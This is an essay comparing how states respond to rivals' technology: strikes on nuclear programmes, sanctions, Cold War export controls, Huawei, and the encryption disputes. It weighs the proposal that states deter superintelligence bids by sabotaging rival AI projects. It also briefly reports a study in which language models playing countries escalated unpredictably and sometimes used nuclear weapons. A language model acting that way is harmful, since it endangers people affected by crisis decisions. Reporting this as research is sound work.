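| Situation | *c* | *p* | *q* | *L* | Cost of waiting | Cost of striking | Cheaper choice |
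|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile rival, one key facility | 10 | 50% | 20% | 40 | 20 | 18 | strike |
| Friendly country | 10 | 50% | 20% | 10 | 5 | 12 | wait |
| Hostile rival, many facilities | 10 | 50% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 26 | wait |
| Hostile rival that can hit back hard | 20 | 50% | 20% | 40 | 20 | 28 | wait |
| Hostile rival whom others would copy | 10 | 50% | 20% | 60 | 30 | 22 | strike |
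| Others already have copies | 10 | 100% | 100% | 60 | 60 | 70 | wait |

The last two rows matter most for the spread hypothesis. If others would copy the rival's success, the strong state has more to lose and more reason to strike. But once they have copied it, striking the rival no longer prevents the spread. Ease of copying can therefore make a strike more or less likely, depending largely on whether the strong state can still act in time.

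These calculations leave out bargaining. War hurts both sides, so there should usually be a deal that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explained why they may fail to reach one. The rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. Inspections help by letting the other side check that power isn't shifting.

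Some statistical work is consistent with this account. Sobek, Foster and Robison found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to a nuclear weapon and drops sharply once it has one. In the table's terms, *p* rises as the programme advances, and then *c* jumps because the target can retaliate with a nuclear weapon.

*Unfair fights*, a study of power asymmetry and early nuclear capability, is relevant to Chomsky's claim about small countries. It argues that preventive conflict is more likely when the rising state starts out much weaker, partly because the stronger state can be more confident of winning. This would put small states in more danger than near-equals, but the reason would be that they are easier to beat, not the example they set.

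### Sanctions and the programmes that never began

Bombing is rare, and most American pressure on nuclear programmes has been economic or political. The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions work better than visible failures such as Pakistan and North Korea suggest, because the threat of sanctions deters some states from starting weapons programmes. Pakistan and North Korea both built the bomb under sanctions.

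In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries pursuing nuclear weapons, which made the threat of sanctions credible. From then on, a government that depended heavily on the United States had a good reason not to start a weapons programme. The governments that started anyway mostly had little to lose or wanted the bomb badly enough to accept the losses, and sanctions failed against them.

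Suppose ten countries are tempted to start a nuclear programme. Eight depend on American trade and protection, so they drop the idea. The other two go ahead, and neither stops when the United States sanctions them. Someone who studies only the sanctions imposed will count two failures and no successes, although the policy prevented eight of the ten programmes.

Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), found that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue the bomb after the sanctions policy began. It also found that threats could stop an existing programme, as in Taiwan, if the government depended on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

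Over the same decades, most countries also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, suppliers tightened their export rules, and the Cold War ended. Miller's comparison between dependent and independent countries accounts for some of this, since the treaty applied to both, but dependent countries also tended to have American protection and so less need for a bomb. I would not put much weight on the exact share of the decline that sanctions explain. But the selection problem is real, and it applies to AI too, because if a threat persuades a developer never to publish a model, no one will record a response.

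### Pressure on friends and the fear of copying

The attack data suggest that states target rivals. But the historian Francis Gavin (2015), who examined the whole range of American measures in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that since 1945 Washington has tried to slow or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons among "friend and foe alike", often regardless of ideology or alliance. Its methods ranged from treaties and security guarantees to sanctions and preventive military action. Anderson and Bell (2023) give a similar list, which also includes cooperation on civilian nuclear energy, sabotage and threats of war, and argue that the foundations of the policy are now eroding.

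The United States could put heavy pressure even on an ally. West Germany took an interest in nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969, while American troops were defending it. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that Washington also had to threaten to abandon the country, because the reassurance commonly thought to persuade allies to give up the bomb may not have been enough.

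Gavin's critics think he makes the policy look too consistent. Reviewers in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017) noted that Washington was often gentler with allies it needed. Pakistan is the clearest case. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, thought the United States put its larger Cold War strategy ahead of nonproliferation when the two clashed.

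Both sides can be right about different levels of response. Friends and rivals alike could face warnings and denial of inputs (steps 1 and 4 on the scale used here), although useful friends sometimes escaped them. Only rivals faced force (step 5). So Washington's dislike of the technology seems to explain much of the pressure, while hostility between particular countries explains most of the bombing.

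There is decent evidence that Washington feared one country's nuclear success would lead others to copy it. Miller's article *Nuclear Dominoes* (2014) describes how China's first test, in October 1964, made American officials worry that India, Japan and others would follow. President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, which urged a much stronger effort to stop further spread. Miller thinks this fear is one reason why the expected chain of proliferation didn't happen.

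But Washington put pressure on the countries that might copy China's example rather than punishing China for setting it. This qualifies the spread hypothesis, which usually leads us to look for a harsh reaction against the original success. When a government cannot effectively punish the country that succeeded first, it may achieve more by pressuring potential imitators.

The United States also tried to make other countries' nuclear successes less visible. According to work by Or Rabinowitz and Miller, discussed in Maddux's forum, it pressed Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to conceal what they had and not to test it, after they had gone ahead despite American objections. An unannounced bomb is nearly as dangerous to its owner's enemies as an announced one, so this pressure makes most sense if the United States cared about how other countries would react.

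### Leaders who saw the same programme differently

China moved steadily closer to a nuclear bomb between 1961 and 1964. Kennedy explored military options against its programme, but Johnson did not pursue them, although the programme was more advanced by then.

In *All Options on the Table*, Rachel Whitlark (2021) attributes the difference to the two men's beliefs. She used archives to study the decisions of five American presidents and three Israeli prime ministers about nuclear programmes in China, North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Syria. Leaders were willing to consider force if they thought the spread of nuclear weapons would destabilise the world and doubted that they could deter a new nuclear power. Those who were less worried about both often never asked for a plan to use it.

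In the table above, this means that leaders choose different values for *L*. The first row favours a strike by only 18 to 20, so a modest change in belief could reverse the decision. These differences in belief may also explain why models that rely only on the balance of power predict too many attacks. Tristan Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91 on “Nuclear Beliefs”*, lists five presidents who, by Whitlark's count, never considered force against a programme that looked threatening: Truman, Johnson, Carter and both Bushes.

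The count depends on a strict definition, under which a leader "considers" force only by involving the security services and asking whether an attack is feasible. Whitlark counts George W. Bush as not having considered force against Syria, yet in the memoir that Fuhrmann quotes, Bush judged that the air force could easily destroy the reactor. Volpe also mentions a few anomalies in the Johnson case. Leaders' beliefs can also be hard to distinguish from excuses, although Whitlark reduces this problem by looking at what leaders thought before they took office.

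If her argument also holds for AI, a model's features may not be enough to predict how a government will react to it. One president might impose sanctions over a model that the next would ignore.

### Iran since June 2025

Fuhrmann and Kreps' data stop in 2000. The largest peacetime attack on a nuclear programme came a quarter of a century later.

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that day, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). The United States joined in, and over 12 days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).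 A second, much longer war began on 28 February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that attacks in this war have also hit nuclear facilities.

Iran fits the older pattern well. It is authoritarian, it has a long history of violence with both attackers, and it was close to being able to make a bomb. The IAEA estimated that it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far from the 90% that a weapon needs. (Iran denies that it wants one.)

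Iran's nuclear programme had other features that should have protected it. During Obama's presidency, Fuhrmann noted that Iran had at least six important facilities, while Iraq and Syria had one each, and that it could retaliate by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Israel and the United States attacked anyway, and a crisis in the strait followed. The attack supports the claim that a sufficiently threatened state will accept severe consequences. It also shows that having several facilities gives limited protection if the attacker has enough aircraft.

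The American government's stated aim was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in a November 2026 speech that "victory is they can never have a nuclear weapon", according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. He also blamed the region's problems on the "expansionist mentality" of Iran's clerics. He therefore gave both the danger of the technology and the character of the rival as reasons. In the passages JNS reports, he didn't mention other countries copying Iran.

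The attacks destroyed buildings and machines, but Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the facilities bombed in June 2025. Before then, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily. The IAEA can't say where the 440 kilograms of enriched uranium are or whether Iran has diverted any of its declared material, and it doesn't know the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant. Iran says inspections can't resume while the United States threatens it.

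After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, which France had supplied and the IAEA had been inspecting, Iraq began a larger secret weapons programme. We can't yet tell whether Iran has done something similar, and the continuing war makes it harder to find out. But a stockpile small enough to move by truck is harder to target than a reactor, and the attackers now know less about it than they did before.

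### Would states sabotage a rival's AI project?

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

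Their argument goes like this.

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others.
2. If it lost control of the system instead, everyone would be in danger.
3. Its rivals therefore have a vital interest in stopping the project, whether or not they expect it to work as planned.
4. They have the means. They could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its computers or power supply through hacking, and in the last resort bomb its data centres.
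5. Knowing this, no state will make an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The two are less alike than the name suggests, because mutual assured destruction deters a state from launching missiles by threatening retaliation afterwards, whereas MAIM depends on attacking a project before it succeeds. That makes it closer to the attack on Osirak. In the table's terms, they think *L* is enormous and sabotage is fairly cheap and effective.

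Critics have mostly attacked the last part. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states may not see the danger in time. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but a better algorithm can produce a leap in ability without a new building. A government could miss the decisive project or bomb a harmless one. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that deterrence needs a clear line that both sides can recognise well before it is too late. "A bid for dominance" is not such a line, whereas an inspector can measure whether uranium has been enriched to 90%.

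Sabotage of training runs is hard to attribute because runs also fail for ordinary reasons. The victim of quiet sabotage might never realise that it had been sent a warning. A state might also blame a rival for its own engineers' mistake and retaliate. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010 while the operators looked for faults in the equipment. Their confusion made the sabotage more effective, but the attack can't have deterred anyone until Iran worked out what had happened.

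Sabotage may also fail because a developer can spread training over several sites and keep backup copies of the weights elsewhere. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states would be able to see enough of rivals' projects, or that sabotage would reliably hold back a determined one. For now, training the largest models takes so many chips and so much electricity that the sites are hard to hide. But developers would have more reason to hide and disperse their sites once they took the threat of sabotage seriously, just as some nuclear programmes went underground.

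Attacks also risk escalation. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned whether threats of preventive attack would make the competition more stable. The nuclear record gives their doubts some support. In Fuhrmann's list, states with nuclear weapons almost never suffer attacks on their nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union considered striking China in 1969 but didn't. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the Gulf War in 1991 and missed. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so we can infer little from the many strikes on Iraq about what either would dare to do to the other.

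In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that spying on AI companies is easier than the critics suppose, and that deterrence can work without perfect information or a precise red line. They have a point, since Israel acted without perfect information in 1981. But acting on imperfect information is more acceptable when the target can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. My guess is that covert sabotage of AI projects is quite plausible, and that an openly admitted attack on an American or Chinese data centre is much less so.

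### What war games add

Since no state is known to have bombed a rival's data centre to stop an AI project, some researchers have used role-play to study the situation. The longest-running example is probably *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years. The facilitators saw races between teams make the situation less stable. International agreements came up repeatedly but did not always hold. Cybersecurity often mattered a great deal, because a lead is worth less when others can steal it.

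The patterns reported from the 43 games are useful hints about what people overlook, but poor evidence about what governments would do. The games were mainly for teaching and exploration, and the patterns come from the organisers' observations. The designers decide which moves exist, and if sabotage is an option, some players will try it. Players don't risk losing a city, an election or a career. An afternoon's game rewards doing something, while real governments can spend years doing nothing. The players had also chosen to attend an event about the dangers of AI. Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider discuss problems of this sort in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022), but still think games can be worthwhile if researchers design them as carefully as other experiments.

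Replacing the players with language models makes matters worse. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play simulated countries. All five tended to escalate unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That is a good reason not to let a model run a crisis, but it is very weak evidence of how people would run one.

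### When there is nothing left to bomb

All the recorded attacks on nuclear programmes had a physical target, although knowledge about the bomb also leaked. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But a country with the designs still had to build the centrifuges and enrich the uranium, which takes years and large buildings. Other states could target these steps even after the designs had spread.

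Published weights are closer to a finished product than to a blueprint, because people who download them don't have to repeat the training. Bombing Moonshot's offices the day after K3's release would have left every downloaded copy in place, as in the last row of the table. At most, it could have frightened other developers.

The analogy with nuclear programmes holds where chips are the main constraint. A state can still try to keep chips from people who want to run the largest open models, or from developers training the next one, which is one reason American controls have concentrated on them.

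*Superintelligence Strategy* partly recognises the problem. Alongside deterrence, it proposes a nonproliferation policy under which governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, and would keep the weights of dangerous models from terrorists and other rogue actors. But governments can only keep weights from these groups while the weights are secret, and a government would have had eleven days between K3's announcement and its release to stop the release by force or threats.

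## Trade restrictions on foreign technology, from the Cold War to Huawei

When a foreign country's strength lies in commercial technology, other governments mostly respond with trade restrictions rather than military force, refusing to sell what the country needs or to buy what it makes. The United States has done this to an enemy (the Soviet Union), an ally (Japan) and a single company (Huawei). Comparing these targets helps to show whether the United States was reacting to the technology's capability, its market share, its owner's alliances, or its adoption by third countries.

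### How CoCom worked

The United States and its allies agreed on what not to sell to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in January 1950 and disbanded in 1994. Its members included Japan and most of NATO. It had no treaty behind it and could not punish anyone. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the founders probably never wrote their agreement down. European members kept the arrangement quiet partly to avoid being seen by the public as discriminating against the Soviet Union, according to Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (2025).

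CoCom's separate lists for weapons and nuclear materials caused little argument. Most disputes were over its industrial list, which covered civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. This list had three grades: members needed CoCom's permission to sell the most sensitive goods, could sell the next grade in limited quantities, and could sell the rest if they monitored how buyers used them. To sell a banned item, a firm needed its government to request an exception and every member to approve it.

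The ban covered 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, at the height of the Korean War. By August 1954, a year after the fighting stopped, it was down to 170. (These are rough measures, since one item can cover a whole class of products, and the early lists even included typewriters, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.)

Soviet industry had not become less capable by 1954, so the list seems to have followed hostility more than capability. The same seems true of China, whose soldiers fought Americans in the Korean War. During that war, CoCom restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union, although China was technically much weaker, and it kept the difference until 1957.

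In the 1970s American officials began to worry about copying. The Bucy Report, a 1976 Defense Department study, argued for controlling design and manufacturing know-how rather than finished products, because a country that knows how to make computers isn't limited to the ones it can buy. This is close to the spread hypothesis, since Washington wanted tighter limits on the form of the technology that was easier to copy. But it feared copying by the Soviet Union itself, not by third countries. Allied governments replied that they had no legal power to control the sale of know-how.

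### What the allies argued about

The United States was both CoCom's strictest member and the one that most often asked for exceptions. In 1977 CoCom rejected 31 of the 1,087 requests it considered, and the United States objected to 30 of the 31. Yet about half of all requests in the 1970s came from American exporters, most likely because computers dominated the requests and American firms led the world in computers.

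Some allies suspected that export controls were also being used for commercial gain. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that members blocked a sale until their own firms could make the same product. In November 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling the Soviet Union wide steel pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. West Germany made its companies cancel signed contracts, while Britain ignored the embargo. The pipeline opened about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe industry. Many Europeans concluded that the real purpose was to protect American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* says this suspicion may have been "utterly unfounded". But the pipeline also supplied Soviet troops, so the embargo served both a military and a commercial purpose.

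Twenty years later the United States tried again to keep its allies from equipping a Soviet pipeline, and failed. In *The Crumbling Embargo?*, Kellman (1985) treats that failure as a sign of a breakdown that had begun much earlier, because allied sales of machinery to the Soviet bloc had been growing rapidly since the 1960s.

### Did it hold the Soviet Union back?

The few estimates of CoCom's effect disagree. Maurice Mountain, assessing the export controls he ran at the Defense Department, judged in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years by the mid-1980s, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China. But Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition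 Today* describes a 1986 CIA report that put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind and called export controls only "possibly" a cause.

The two agencies may have measured different things, but if they could not agree on the size of the gap, they could hardly say how much of it CoCom had caused. CoCom was also only one of several barriers between the blocs. *The economic consequences of geopolitical fragmentation* (2024) lists import quotas, licensing requirements and limits on trade finance among the others.

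The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of banned technology, and by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working on stealing it. Using it was harder, because a factory manager who stopped to install new equipment might miss his production quota. According to Merton, many of the 4,000 photocopiers that Xerox sold the country stood unused, and a 1975 survey, years after the sale, found that 85% of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand.

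The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* argues that Cold War export controls succeeded, but that Soviet and Chinese economic isolation helped considerably. CoCom probably slowed the Soviet military somewhat, but the Soviet economy seems to have been the bigger obstacle.

### Sputnik

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. If the capability and visibility of a rival's technology provoked harsh measures, Sputnik should have provoked them. The whole world could follow the satellite, and a rocket able to put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

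The US government responded mainly by spending money at home, which is step 1 on the response scale. In 1958 it founded NASA and the military research agency ARPA, and Congress paid for more teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Meanwhile, CoCom shortened its embargo list from 181 items in March 1958 to 118 in July because its European members wanted more trade.

The enforcement explanation fits well here because the Soviet Union already had the rocket, and no embargo could take it away. Investment at home also seems to be a common response to foreign competition. *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers two centuries, links government efforts to speed up technology adoption to worries about rising competition from abroad. *Innovation and Threats* (2020) finds that countries facing greater external threats innovate more. Neither result shows whether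 the same governments also tried to hold their rivals back.

### Japan, an ally that sold too much

By 1986 Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in worldwide semiconductor sales, and they were strongest in memory chips. Japan was an ally that hosted American troops, so its success posed no direct military threat. American chip makers complained that Japanese firms sold below cost abroad and were protected at home.

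In the semiconductor agreement of 1986, Japan promised to monitor the prices of its exported chips. A confidential side letter acknowledged that the American industry expected foreign firms to have a little over 20% of the Japanese market within five years. In April 1987 President Reagan declared that Japan had not kept the agreement, and put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including some computers, televisions and power tools. He exempted chips because American computer makers needed them.

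The United States used these tariffs to put pressure on Japan over market share, not to deny it technology. The agreement also required Japan to prevent sales below cost in third countries, because the United States worried about losing sales there and about rival manufacturers buying cheap chips. Nobody needed to fear that those countries would copy Japan's methods. The alliance with Japan apparently limited what the United States would do, since it never tried to cut off the Japanese chip industry's inputs as it had the Soviet Union's. The United States also paid about half the cost of Sematech, a research consortium of American chip makers.

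Commercial losses were becoming harder to separate from national security. Borrus and Zysman (1991) argued in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security* that failing technological leadership would soon undermine American power, which implied that even sales by an ally's companies could be dangerous.

The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair involved a more conventional danger. In 1987 American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than before. Investigators learned that Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in breach of CoCom's rules. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment.

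In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barred Toshiba Machine's parent, Toshiba, from federal contracts. The law did not name the French firms. Anger over trade with Japan probably made the reaction fiercer (some members of Congress had smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol), but it doesn't explain why Congress also punished a Norwegian company. The machines had given the main enemy a military capability. Since the Soviet Union was already under embargo, Washington punished the suppliers, much as it had put pressure on India and Japan after China's nuclear test.

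### Aircraft, satellites and television

Michael Mastanduno examined three other disputes with Japan in *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991). A state cares about relative gains when it judges a deal by who gains more. Suppose a joint project would be worth $3 billion to the United States and $5 billion to Japan. A US government interested only in its own wealth would accept, but one that feared falling behind Japan might refuse or demand a larger share.

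The cases differed in what Washington did:

- **Fighter aircraft.** The United States had agreed to help Japan develop the FSX, a fighter based on the American F-16. In 1989, after critics warned that Japan would use the technology to build a competing aircraft industry, the Bush administration reopened the deal. It obtained a firmer promise of about 40% of the production work for American firms and limited Japan's access to flight-control software.
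- **Satellites.** Japan reserved government satellite contracts for its own young industry. Washington threatened trade retaliation, and in 1990 Japan opened its purchases of non-research satellites to foreign bidders.
- **High-definition television.** Japan led in a technology that many people expected to transform consumer electronics and increase demand for chips. American companies asked for government support on a large scale. The Bush administration refused, because senior officials opposed choosing industries to subsidise.

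Mastanduno found that worry about relative gains was real and had grown as the American economic lead shrank. Whether it became policy depended on domestic factors, mainly officials' belief in free markets and which parts of the government controlled the decision. Pressing Japan to open its satellite market fit free-market principles, but subsidising television makers did not.

Three disputes with one ally are a small sample, but they count somewhat against the idea that the technologies that spread most widely provoke the strongest reaction. Television was the technology most likely to end up in every home and to help other industries, yet it provoked the weakest response.

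### Huawei and 5G

By 2018, the Chinese company Huawei had become the world's largest maker of telephone equipment. It was a leading supplier of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, and its equipment was cheap. American officials warned that China's government could use the equipment for spying or sabotage. In 2018, Congress banned federal agencies from buying it.

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to supply it. The official reason was Huawei's alleged violation of sanctions on Iran. Huawei could still have the chips it designed made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so in May 2020 the department extended its controls to Huawei-designed chips made abroad with American equipment or software. In August it added chips designed by others. Almost every advanced chip factory used American tools, so the rule applied even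 to companies that supplied Huawei entirely from outside the United States. Washington later used similar rules against Chinese AI developers.

American diplomats also urged allies to keep Huawei out of their networks, and hinted that they might otherwise share less intelligence. Australia had already excluded the company in August 2018. In January 2020 Britain decided to allow Huawei up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. After the chip rule cut off Huawei's supplies in May, British security officials concluded that they could no longer be confident in its equipment, because the company would have to replace tested components. In July the government ordered the equipment removed by the end of 2027.

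Huawei is the trade case with the best evidence that adoption by third countries mattered. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the American campaign as an effort to keep Huawei's equipment out of 5G networks worldwide. Commercial rivalry is a weaker explanation for the campaign, since no large American company sold complete 5G networks and American chip makers stood to lose a major customer.

The reaction to Huawei's spread depended on the company being Chinese. Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland also sold 5G networks around the world, and Washington encouraged countries to buy them. Installing Huawei's equipment also did not enable customers to copy the technology. It made them dependent on the company for years of parts and updates, which is nearly the opposite of what happens when someone downloads an open-weight model.

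ZTE, a smaller Chinese equipment maker, is a rough comparison for Huawei. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut ZTE off from American suppliers over sales to Iran and North Korea, and ZTE soon stopped most of its business. The department lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and replace its leadership. Huawei got no similar release, which may be because of its greater reach, but Trump had also promised China's president, Xi Jinping, to help ZTE.

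Kennedy and Lim (2018) offered a broader explanation in *The innovation imperative*, published the year before Huawei's listing. A rising country can grow for a while on cheap labour and borrowed methods, but to keep rising it must "acquire and develop new technologies" (quoted in Joshi), whether by inventing, buying or taking them. They argue that these efforts can harm the dominant state's security and weaken the international order it leads, and that the dominant state reacts to those effects.

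This account helps explain why Washington treated Huawei's networks differently from Ericsson's. If many countries depend on a rival's equipment, the rival may gain access to their communications and more influence over technical standards. The account is less useful for predicting how severe a response will be, because most important Chinese innovations could affect either security or the international order. It is also compatible with complaints about conduct, since a government may object to stolen technology even when it doesn't fear the result.

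### What the measures did to Huawei

The chip rule hurt Huawei badly. It was briefly the world's largest smartphone seller, in the second quarter of 2020. That November it sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, which could not get enough components under Huawei's ownership. According to Huawei's annual reports, revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, a drop of almost 29%. By 2024 it had recovered to 862 billion.

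The network business adapted more easily, because Huawei could build 5G base stations with older chips. In 2023 it released the Mate 60, a phone with an advanced chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls the company "arguably stronger" than before. That is fair with regard to its independence from American suppliers, but its sales in 2024 were still slightly below those of 2020.

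Restrictions may also encourage the target to invent substitutes. Liu, Liu and colleagues studied Chinese firms after the United States tightened controls on goods with military uses in 2007, and concluded in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (2025) that such controls can speed up innovation in the targeted country. However, the 2007 rule was much milder than the measures against Huawei. A company also needs enough money and time to develop substitutes, and Huawei had both, along with a government that badly wanted it to survive.

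## Government action against freely published technology

Washington could cut Huawei off from chips, but no government can take back a program that people have already copied. The closest precedents for open-weight models are therefore four disputes over things that people published, or were about to publish, for anyone to use: encryption, bird-flu research, designs for printable guns and a program for hiding payments. These disputes are well known because a government reacted, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments react.

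### Encryption in the 1970s

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by courier. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published an idea for avoiding this step. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble messages to them, and a private key, which is the only key that can unscramble those messages. Two strangers can then exchange secret messages even over a tapped line.

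The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. Diffie and Hellman had worked it out without seeing any secret material. The agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, notice the weaknesses in their existing codes, and learn something about American codes, which stayed in use for decades.

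In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that if cryptography research was presented at a coming symposium, it and its authors might face prosecution under arms export law. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that Meyer gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. A Senate committee found that he had written on his own initiative, so the best-known threat in the dispute may not have been a government act. Hellman presented his students' papers for them because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor could better withstand a court case, but the government prosecuted nobody.

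By then it was late to suppress the idea. Researchers at MIT had offered a report on RSA, their public-key system, to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it. The NSA had reviewed the application for the grant that funded the work. According to the agency's internal history, it missed the danger because the proposal was so general.

Formal measures were not much more successful. The Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two encryption inventions, threatening one inventor with two years in prison, and withdrew both within months of a public outcry. A bill to restrict cryptographic research was "dead on arrival" in Congress. The NSA settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent it their papers before publication. Of about 46 papers it had seen by 1982, it thought two had implications for national security.

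### How export controls slowed encryption anyway

The government controlled encryption products more successfully than papers. It treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed an individual licence naming the foreign customer to export it. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain how this also weakened encryption at home. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a second, stronger version for Americans was expensive to build, so most companies sold the weaker export version to everyone.

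In 1992 the government agreed to approve certain products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A personal computer could break such a key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 (2^16) times as much work to break.

Diffie and Landau think that export controls kept encryption from spreading widely for forty years. Neither is neutral, since Diffie had invented part of the technology and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that wanted the controls removed. Bobby Inman, who ran the NSA from 1977, gives a simpler reason for the slow spread, at least in the early years. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that good systems became available, but outside governments "there was no demand" for them. The controls probably mattered more in the 1990s, after ordinary businesses went online.

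### PGP and the Bernstein case

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), Zimmermann recalls asking a friend to mark the copy on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, as "US only". The label didn't stop anyone abroad from downloading the program. Zimmermann writes in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021) that by September 1992 volunteers had helped him produce a version in ten foreign languages.

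Federal prosecutors were investigating Zimmermann by early 1993. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone, and the U.S. Attorney's Office declined to give a reason in its announcement (*US DoJ Zimmermann Press Release*, 1996). The prosecutor, William Keane, cautioned against concluding that "the Internet is now free for export", in a Wall Street Journal quotation preserved in a 1996 post to the Cypherpunks mailing list. Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the decision. MIT Press had printed PGP's source code in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government had not objected.

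The book allows an unusually clean test of the spread hypothesis. Under the rules of the late 1990s, encryption code on a disk or a website needed a licence, but the same code on paper did not, although officials reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan. The two versions had the same author and did the same thing, and the government restricted the one that was easier to copy, as the hypothesis predicts. But the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects books especially well, so officials may simply have avoided a court case they expected to lose.

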